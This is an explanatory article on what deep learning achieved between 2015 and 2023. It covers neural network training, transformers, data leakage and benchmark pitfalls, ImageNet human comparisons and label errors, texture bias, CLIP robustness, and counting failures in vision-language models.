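# What deep learning achieved from 2015 to 2023, and where its abilities stayed immature

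## How deep learning works and how its results are tested

Deep learning is a way of programming a computer with examples instead of hand-written rules. To sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, an engineer builds a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The engineer then runs a procedure that changes those numbers a little at a time until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of labelled photographs. "Deep" refers to the number of stages, or layers, in the chain.

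The idea of deep learning is decades old. It took over computer vision after 2012, when a deep network almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to choose which of a thousand categories matched the object in a photograph. In their 2018 Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit that win to the million or so labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected, and to Alex Krizhevsky's efficient use of GPUs, graphics chips that carry out many multiplications at once.

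Between 2015 and 2023, researchers reported deep learning systems that matched or beat people, or the best earlier methods, at recognising images, translating, answering questions, playing games and predicting the shapes of proteins. Some of those reports have held up much better than others. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how the systems work and a close look at how their developers measured performance.

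### Layers, weights and training

The basic operation in a neural network is the weighted sum. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight and adds up the products. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −2, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Most units then apply a fixed rule to the sum. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this unit would output 0. Without a nonlinear rule like this, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

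A layer consists of many units that apply different weights to the same inputs, and its outputs become the next layer's inputs. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last one produces a score for every category. Bengio and colleagues believe depth helps because each layer combines the features below it into more abstract ones. They point out that deep networks often do better on new data than shallow ones with the same number of weights.

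Training starts from more or less random weights. A loss function turns the network's mistakes into a single number, and the aim is to reduce it. The procedure uses calculus to find each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction: new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

If a network's only weight is 2, it turns an input of 1 into an output of 2. If the right answer is 0.5, the squared error, or loss, is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25, and its gradient is 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, and the loss falls to 1.44. The gradient is now 2.4, so the next step takes the weight to 1.46 and the loss to about 0.92. Further steps bring the weight closer to 0.5. A real network updates all its weights at once, using backpropagation, which computes every gradient by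 passing the error back from the last layer to the first. Each step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy but quick to compute. Engineers call this method stochastic gradient descent.

The loss falls whenever some pattern in the data yields the right answer, even if that pattern is irrelevant to the task. This happens because nothing in the training procedure specifies the task as a person understands it, and it causes many of the problems with reported results.

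### Attention and the transformer

An ordinary layer has fixed weights once training ends, so the third input always gets the third weight. This suits language badly, because the word that determines another word's meaning may be next to it or twenty words away. Until 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and so cannot process its words in parallel during training. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence and built a translation system, the transformer, around attention, an operation that computes new weights for every sentence.

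Each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Learned weights turn that vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. The operation is then

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a query or key. Take the words "river bank flooded" and follow the query for "bank", with d = 4 and invented numbers. Let that query be (1, 1, 1, 1).

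| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.58 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | (0, 1) |
| flooded | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | (1, 1) |

The product of a query and a key is their dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Softmax raises *e* to each scaled dot product and divides each power by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.21 × (0, 1) + 0.21 × (1, 1) = (0.79, 0.42). More than half of the weight in this sum is on "river", so the next layer can treat "bank" as the edge of a river.

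Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. If the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where the gradients are almost zero and training stalls. Without the division, the weight on "river" in the example would rise from 0.58 to 0.79.

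The original transformer ran eight such operations in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values of length 64, so that different "heads" could pick up different relations between words. An ordinary small network followed each attention layer. The system had two halves, one for the source sentence and one for the translation, and each stacked six of these blocks. Attention ignores word order, so the model added a position signal to each word's vector. When a transformer writes text, a mask blocks attention to later words. With the mask on, "bank" could draw only on "river" (weight 0.73) and itself (0.27). The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier English-to-German system by more than two points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

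Transformers came to dominate work on language and then many other areas. Game-playing systems also use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Image generators mostly use diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and scale

Labels are expensive and carry little information. As Bengio and colleagues note, a label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits, which for a thousand categories is about ten bits per photograph. Text needs no added labels, because a network can be trained to predict a hidden word and its prediction can be checked against the original. Pretraining means training a network in this way on a large general collection of data. Fine-tuning then continues the training from the pretrained weights on a narrower task, often with few labelled examples. A language model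 is a network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text, so it can also write text.

Pretraining made enormous collections of unlabelled text useful, and developers began using them. The figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication.

| System | Published | Operations in training | Training data (words or tokens) |
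|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge recurrent model | December 2015 | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 930,000 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 billion |
| BERT-Large (Google) | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 370 billion |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 580 billion |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 trillion |

A token is a word or part of a word. The data column counts unique items, so a hundred different photographs count as a hundred data points no matter how many times the network processes them, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026). The GPT-4 figures are estimates.

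The table overstates the growth because its first row is a small academic experiment. Training Google's translation system of September 2016 already took 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, more than OpenAI's GPT-2 needed in 2019. Trends across many systems are a fairer guide. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and it estimates that language datasets grew 3.7-fold a year. Over eight years, those rates compound to factors of roughly 80,000 and 35,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, most of the growth in computing came from higher spending, and better hardware contributed less. The group attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale. Growth continues, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put the computing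 power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times that of a year earlier.

### Five checks on a reported achievement

Large networks can fit their training examples very closely without doing equally well on new ones. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, tested twelve well-known image networks on a sample of their own training photographs and on photographs outside the training set. All twelve were more accurate on the training photographs, by 7.7 to 19.1 percentage points. Researchers therefore set aside some examples, called a test set, and use them only to measure performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their systems.

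A headline such as "95% accurate" nearly always means 95% on one benchmark. Five checks show how much more it means than that. Their order matters because failing an early check usually makes the later ones pointless.

### Check 1: independence of the test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it more exactly as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In language models, leakage is usually called contamination, meaning that the training text included the test questions.

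Kapoor and Narayanan group eight types of leakage into three categories. First, researchers may fail to keep training and test data separate, for instance by leaving duplicates in both or by using the whole dataset to choose the most predictive input variables before splitting it. Second, they may include a variable that gives the answer away, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. Third, the test examples may not represent the cases the claim is about, as when the claim concerns new patients but tissue images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. This definition is broader than earlier ones, which did not count every kind of unrepresentative test as leakage.

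With it, the two researchers gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews identifying 648 affected papers in 30 fields. These totals are minimums, because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code. They are weak evidence of how common the fault is in science as a whole, because nobody drew a representative sample. They also cover all of machine learning, including methods much simpler than deep networks. Rates vary widely between reviews. One found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers that predicted legal outcomes, and another in 16 of 62 radiology papers.

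Later audits have measured how much leakage inflates reported accuracy. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and found leakage in the evaluations of about 65%. A typical mistake was to cut each person's recording into pieces a few seconds long and split the pieces at random between training and test, which lets a model recognise the person instead of the illness. The median accuracy was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without. In their own tests on 28 people, half of them patients, one model scored 97% when the pieces were split at random and 65% when each person's pieces were kept together in either training or test, where guessing would give 50%. A large pretrained transformer fell from 98% to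 73% on the same data.

Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and found a similar drop, from 94% to 66%, in one that tried both kinds of split. They also found that the share of studies using methods with a high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The first figure is based on three studies, so the trend may be weaker than it looks.

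Peer review does not reliably catch data leakage. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found its leakage. Readers can at least check whether a paper clearly states how the researchers split the data and by what unit, such as patient, hospital, date or protein family.

### Check 2: the baseline or human comparison

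A score is informative only when compared with a baseline, which may be a simpler method, an older method or human performance. Researchers have long left out the simple baseline, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by mistake, which can make a poor system look good. For example, if one case in a hundred is positive, a program that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate.

Papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that computes one weighted sum and converts it to a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper in their review that made this claim. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better.

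Comparisons with humans need even more care. "Human parity" normally means that a system's average score equals the average of particular people on a particular test, while "superhuman" should mean that it beat the best players or experts under stated conditions. Both claims depend on who the people were, how long they had, and whether they saw the same information as the machine. For Alzheimer's disease, Young and colleagues put the accuracy of ordinary clinical assessment at 70–85%, and that of deep learning studies that properly separated training and test data at 66–90%. Those deep learning results are respectable but unremarkable compared with clinical assessment, although the 95–99% reported by studies with data leakage looked revolutionary.

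In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, a set of interviews with researchers (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Melanie Mitchell argues that bar exams and medical licensing tests rest on assumptions that hold for people and not for machines. A person who passes has usually learned a good deal that the exam does not ask about, but a program that passes may not have.

### Check 3: a fresh test

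Any test set is a sample, so scores on it have sampling error even when no test items have leaked into training. If a system gets a share p of n test items right, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where 10,000 images give 1.96 × √(0.25/10,000) = 0.0098, or about one percentage point either way. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives the same upper limit for a test of that size. At 95% accuracy with the same number of images, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points. For 28 people, the size of the small schizophrenia dataset, the margin can reach 19 points, so a ranking of two methods on such a test is very unreliable.

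A fresh test uses new examples that researchers collect by the same method as the original benchmark. Recht and colleagues split any fall in the score into three parts: sampling error, whose size the formula gives; the effect of years of reuse, in which researchers keep design choices that happen to suit one set of test items; and unintended differences between the old collection and the new. When they repeated the ImageNet test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than chance would explain, and they blamed mainly the unintended differences. Contests in which an outside party holds the test answers until the end guard against the reuse problem.

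### Check 4: changed conditions and opponents

A fresh test uses data collected in the same way as the training data, but the data a system receives in actual use can differ. This difference is called distribution shift. Google Flu Trends, announced in 2008, predicted the course of influenza in the United States very well from people's web searches. Then search habits changed, and its predictions worsened over the following flu seasons. Rohlfs also describes how image networks became less accurate and overconfident when they received low-resolution versions of photographs, so their confidence scores gave poor warning of the errors.

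Many failures under changed conditions come from shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. If most of the Alzheimer's scans in a collection come from one hospital's scanner, a network can score well by detecting the scanner, because nothing in the training procedure favors features of the brain. Young and colleagues found that 79.5% of the 44 studies they reviewed did not control for confounders such as age or scanner type, and only 15.9% tested the system on an independent dataset, which is the obvious way to expose a shortcut.

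Kyunghyun Cho, another researcher whom Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, objects that people who tune a method on a benchmark for distribution shift have already used information about the shift to design the method. He thinks they should specify the kind of shift and finalize the method before running any test.

A system faces its hardest test against an opponent, such as a fraudster or a strong board-game player, who studies it and looks for inputs on which it fails. A good average score on ordinary cases doesn't rule out very poor results on those inputs.

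### Check 5: a measured effect in use

A system can pass the first four checks and still have no practical effect, because its users ignore it or because the benchmark measured something that was not limiting results. Testing for a practical effect requires comparing outcomes with and without the system, such as how many patients were treated in time, how many hours the work took, or how many compounds worked in the laboratory.

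Part of the gap between a system's test score and its practical effect comes from how common the illness is among the people tested. The open datasets that Racz and Csukly used contain about as many patients as healthy people, while schizophrenia affects about 1% of the population. Suppose a system is right 86% of the time for both groups, the median for the leakage-free studies, and a health service uses it to screen 10,000 people. It would flag 86 of the 100 who have the illness and 1,386 of the 9,900 who do not, so about one flagged person in seventeen would be ill. The proportion would be far higher among patients whom a psychiatrist had already referred. Whether the tool then helped anyone would depend on what the psychiatrist did differently because of it, which accuracy does not measure.

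## Recognising objects in photographs

In 2012, deep learning won the ImageNet competition, which involved naming the object in a photograph. In 2015, a network had a lower error rate on this task than a trained person, which led to claims of human-level vision based on one test and a comparison with one person. Researchers spent the next decade working out how far the result held beyond that comparison, and some of the most useful evidence dates from 2026.

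### The ImageNet task

ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs from the web, sorted by nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the fixed part of ImageNet used in the competition. The competition's 1,000 categories included abacus, broccoli, cowboy boot and more than 120 kinds of dog. Developers trained their systems on about 1.28 million labelled photographs and tried out designs on a validation set of 50,000 more. The organisers calculated final scores on 100,000 test photographs, whose labels they kept on their server.

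Every photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone on it. The competition therefore allowed five answers per photograph. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose label is not among a system's five highest-scoring categories. Top-1 error is the share whose label is not the single highest-scoring category. The best single network of 2015 had a top-5 error of 4.49% and a top-1 error of 19.38%.

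### Convolution and the residual block

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 150,528 numbers. Each unit in an ordinary layer would need a separate weight for each number. The layer would also have to learn to detect a cat's ear in the top left corner separately from the same ear in the bottom right.

Convolution avoids both problems. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter and usually three by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Suppose each row of a filter is (−1, 0, 1). On a patch where each row of pixels reads 2, 2, 9, each row contributes −2 + 0 + 9 = 7, and the total is 21. On a patch of uniform brightness the total is 0. The grid of totals, called a feature map, has high values wherever the picture gets brighter from left to right. The filter uses the same weights at every position,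 so for a colour image it needs only 27, nine for each colour channel, all learned in training.

Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. Some move each filter two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the map. In a typical network from 2015, the maps shrank from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7 while the number of filters per layer grew from 64 to 512. The network then averaged each final map and turned the averages into 1,000 category scores.

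He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that adding layers to a plain network made it less accurate. A network with 18 layers had a top-1 error of 27.94%, and one with 34 layers had 28.54%. Overfitting was not the cause, because the deeper network also made more errors on its training photographs. A 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one if its 16 extra layers passed their input on unchanged, but the training procedure failed to find a solution that good.

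Their remedy was the residual block,

y = F(x) + x

where x is the list of numbers entering a block of two or three layers and F(x) is what those layers compute from it. A shortcut connection carries x around the layers and adds it to their output. If x = (1, 2) and F(x) = (0.1, −0.3), the block outputs (1.1, 1.7). When the best thing a block can do is nothing, its weights only have to shrink towards zero, whereas a plain block would have to learn to reproduce x exactly.

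The addition needs no extra weights, so the comparison with plain networks is fair. With it, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network hardly changed. A network of 152 layers then trained without trouble and used fewer operations per image than VGG-16, a popular plain network with 16 layers. The 3.57% top-5 error that won the 2015 competition came from combining the scores of six such networks of different depths. Kaiming He and colleagues did not establish why deep plain networks train badly. They thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause and conjectured that such networks improve extremely slowly during training. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, a residual network with 1,202 layers did worse than one with 110.

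### The human baseline

The usual figure for human performance on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and the annotator chose five categories. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know some of the categories existed. The team therefore used two annotators who practised first, and compared them with GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, on the same photographs.

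| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
| Test photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

A 2014 network made more errors than one annotator and far fewer than the other, who made nearly half of their errors by overlooking the right category in the list. The first annotator's error rate, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a sampling margin of about 1.1 points either way. The residual networks' 3.57% error rate in 2015 is below that range, so they did beat this annotator on this task.

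The kinds of error matter more than the totals. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% involved telling apart similar breeds or species, and another 24% came from not thinking of a category. GoogLeNet had little trouble with breeds. The test includes 120 kinds of dog, so it favours a memory for breeds that most people lack and don't need. Of GoogLeNet's errors, 21% involved small or thin objects, 13% involved photographs with artistic filters, and about 6% involved drawings, toys and statues. None of the annotator's errors came from an object being small or thin, and none were on drawings or toys.

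The annotators' scores were also far from the best that people could do. Both annotators labelled the same 204 photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error there was 4.9%. The pooled figure is too favourable to the humans, since it assumes someone always knows which annotator to believe, but it shows that the two made different mistakes.

### New photographs by the same recipe

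In 2019 Recht and colleagues repeated the construction of ImageNet's validation set. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the source of much of the original set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 candidates and marked those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation photographs, so the team could measure selection frequency for the old set too. They then drew ten new photographs per category, with a spread of frequencies similar to the old set's, and removed wrong labels by hand.

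Every classifier did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, by roughly the 11 to 14 points mentioned earlier (the eight in the paper's main table lost between 10.3 and 12.5). To sort out the causes, the team wrote the difference between the error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ as a sum of three gaps:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, and D and D′ are the hypothetical unlimited supplies of photographs from which the two sets came. The bracketed terms represent the three causes already described: tuning to the old test set (the adaptivity gap), differences between the two collections (the distribution gap) and sampling error, which is too small to matter here.

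A single classifier cannot separate the first two gaps, but dozens of them from different years can. The new accuracy turned out to follow the old one along a straight line:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

The 152-layer residual network scored 78.3% on the old set. The line predicts a score of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new set, and the network scored 67.0%.

| Classifier | Old top-1 accuracy | Predicted by the line | Measured on new photographs |
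|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

Recht and colleagues reject overfitting to the old test photographs as the main cause of the drop in accuracy on the new ones. Later classifiers had gone through more rounds of tuning, so if researchers had been fitting their designs to the old set, these classifiers would have gained much less on the new set than on the old. The line relating new accuracy to old accuracy would then have a slope below 1. Its slope is 1.11, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the line would look the same if tuning had lowered every classifier's accuracy on the new photographs by about the same number of points.

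Their evidence for the distribution gap is more direct. They built two further test sets from the same pool, with more obvious pictures. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set when the average selection frequency was 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 2.1 points higher at 0.93. A small change in which correctly labelled photographs were included moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as separated all the convolutional networks after AlexNet. It is therefore hard to attach much meaning to a lead of one or two points over a person. A small experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested that the new pictures hardest for the networks were not noticeably harder for people.

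### Wrong labels

A classifier also loses points when the label is wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated, from an inspection of errors on 1,500 photographs, that 0.3% of labels were wrong. The newest estimate, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), is about forty times higher. The team relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch. Seven people it had trained drew a box around every object that stands out at first glance, with suggestions from several AI models.

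Annotators found no object from any ImageNet category in 3.8% of the photographs. In another 8.3%, they boxed at least one such object, but none matched the original label. These two groups make up the roughly 12% of labels that are wrong. One snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the annotators traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the animal as a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category.

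This throws some doubt on the 2015 comparison with humans. The 152-layer network's five answers left out the official label for only 4.49% of the same 50,000 photographs. If about 12% of the labels are wrong, its answers must have included the incorrect label for at least 7.5% of the photographs, well over half of the mislabelled ones. Some of those labels are close to correct, and a list of five similar animals would include them anyway. But the network had also trained on a million labels produced in much the same way, with similar mistakes, while the human annotators had practised on a few hundred pictures. Part of the network's lead may therefore come from skill at predicting the labellers' choices.

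Correcting the labels changes some systems' scores more than others. Volkov and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any object they had drawn a box around. This raised the top-1 accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, stayed at about 91.4%, so its lead shrank from about 19 points to about 14.

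Wrong labels are most common among the hardest photographs. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the validation photographs and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear result from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set (slightly below Volkov's figure because Guo set aside unclear cases). By these numbers, about one in five mislabelled photographs were misclassified by all 66 classifiers, compared with one in sixty correctly labelled ones.

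Another 26% of the unanimous failures had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% showed what a reader would expect of images that defeat every classifier, a single object with a correct label. Benchmark builders often make harder tests by keeping the examples that current models get wrong, and Guo found that the stricter this filter is, the larger the share of wrong labels among the examples kept. The new photographs of 2019 have the same problem, with wrong labels on 67% of those that all 66 classifiers missed.

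### Texture and unusual viewpoints

Label errors explain many of the remaining failures on ImageNet itself, but not why accuracy falls when pictures change in ways that hardly trouble people. One reason is that networks can use cues that people mostly ignore. *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 1,280 pictures in which the shape of one object had the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that did not favour shape or texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

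When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. VGG-16 did so 17.2% of the time, a 50-layer residual network 22.1%, and AlexNet 42.9%. These percentages leave out the many other answers, which were given because some of the blended pictures were hard for both people and networks.

Networks can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. Those restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, still reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The team then repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained the 50-layer network on the result. The share of its choices based on shape rose from 22% to 81%, which suggests that the bias towards texture came largely from the data. Training only on painted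 pictures lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on the originals raised it to 76.7% and made the network better at locating objects.

Viewpoint and background also affect accuracy. For the ObjectNet test set, Barbu and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph household objects at home from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. The set contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Accuracy on the shared categories was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the scenes were cluttered, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming another object in the photograph. He drew a box around the intended object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared categories and ran six networks on only the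 contents of the boxes.

When Borji cropped the photographs to the object, the networks' accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on full scenes in his own code, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. The gain over the published results was only 10 to 15 points, because his networks did worse on full scenes than those in the original paper. Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even on the most generous assumption. He also found wrong labels and objects that he could hardly recognise himself. The original drop overstated the networks' weakness, but a large part of the drop was real.

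### Learning from captions

The biggest improvement on changed pictures came from training on far more images, often with something other than category labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

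In a batch of three photographs with their captions, the score of a photograph and a caption is the dot product of their vectors. Suppose the first photograph scores 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with the other two. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The loss is the negative logarithm of the weight on the right caption, here −ln(0.94) ≈ 0.07. If the 4 and the 1 were swapped, that weight would be 0.05 and the loss about 3.1. The procedure does the same for each caption across the three photographs and adjusts both networks to reduce the total. Real batches contain thousands of pairs, so the networks must distinguish each photograph's caption from thousands of wrong ones.

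To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a teapot", and chooses the category whose caption scores as the best match for the picture. The user can change the categories at any time without further training, and CLIP needs no ImageNet labels.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared CLIP and 51 other models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches and images with added noise. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets, but people still did better on five: sketches, silhouettes, outline drawings, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. CLIP came close to the human results on every measure. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which keeps the comparison fair to networks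 that process an image in a single pass, but they would probably have scored higher with more time.

It is unclear which part of CLIP's recipe makes it robust. Training an ordinary residual network on ImageNet images relabelled by CLIP did not make the network more robust. A residual network trained on images and captions, as CLIP was, did very poorly on altered pictures. The benefit seems to come from combining that training with a transformer as the image network. Across all the models, the size of the training set mattered more than the design.

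Two observers with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so the team also measured error consistency, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement). Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 95% of the time, their expected agreement by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 93% gives an error consistency of only (0.93 − 0.905)/0.095 ≈ 0.26. By this measure, most models made errors similar to one another's but different from people's, though CLIP was among the exceptions on sketches.

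In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data, grouping the alterations by how much they lowered human accuracy and dropping those that reduced people to guessing. Models trained on images and text together, including CLIP, made the most consistently human-like errors under both mild and severe alterations. Convolutional networks resembled people fairly well under mild alterations, but their error consistency with people fell to nearly zero under severe blur or noise. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with each other. The study used models several years old, so it does not settle how the newest systems compare.

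### Practical image collections

Most of these tests still use web photographs or altered versions of them. People who want to sort satellite images or identify animals in a nature reserve need to know whether a better ImageNet score will help them. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical use.

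Among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, ten more points on ImageNet were associated with a gain of 2.9 points on microscope images of proteins and 1.1 points on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves, eye photographs and satellite images, the gain was half a point or less. Higher scores were possible on the eye photographs, where the winner of a public competition scored 0.936 on a scale of agreement with clinicians, compared with 0.896 for a 50-layer residual network with extra training data and 0.890 for a 152-layer one. Adding altered copies of the training pictures raised the score on the eye photographs more than using a newer network did.

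Earlier work had found that better ImageNet networks did consistently better on twelve other benchmarks, but Fang and colleagues point out that all twelve consist of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. Their results do not show that ImageNet pretraining is useless, because they concern only the later gains, from roughly 70% upwards, and come from a small sample of six collections. Newer training methods can still help. A fine-tuned CLIP model reached 83.4% on the wildlife pictures, beating all 19 networks.

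### Counting objects

Since 2023 most people have encountered image recognition through vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and give written answers to questions about a picture. They can describe complicated scenes well but still fail at counting. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to count between 1 and 20 plain, non-overlapping triangles, squares or circles on a white background.

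With one kind of shape in the picture, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the exact number 58% of the time, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% for Google's smaller Gemma 3. With three kinds of shape, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 30% and GPT-4o to 23%. The abstract calls the models reliable on a single kind of shape, which these figures do not support. The errors were often small, though, and Gemini's answers for a single kind of shape were off by 4% on average. The prompts asked for a short answer without written reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

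Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the stage at which counting fails. They trained a small model on pictures of Go boards with up to 49 black stones, while its language half learned to count characters in text up to 99. The model counted every board with up to 49 stones correctly and every board with 50 or more incorrectly.

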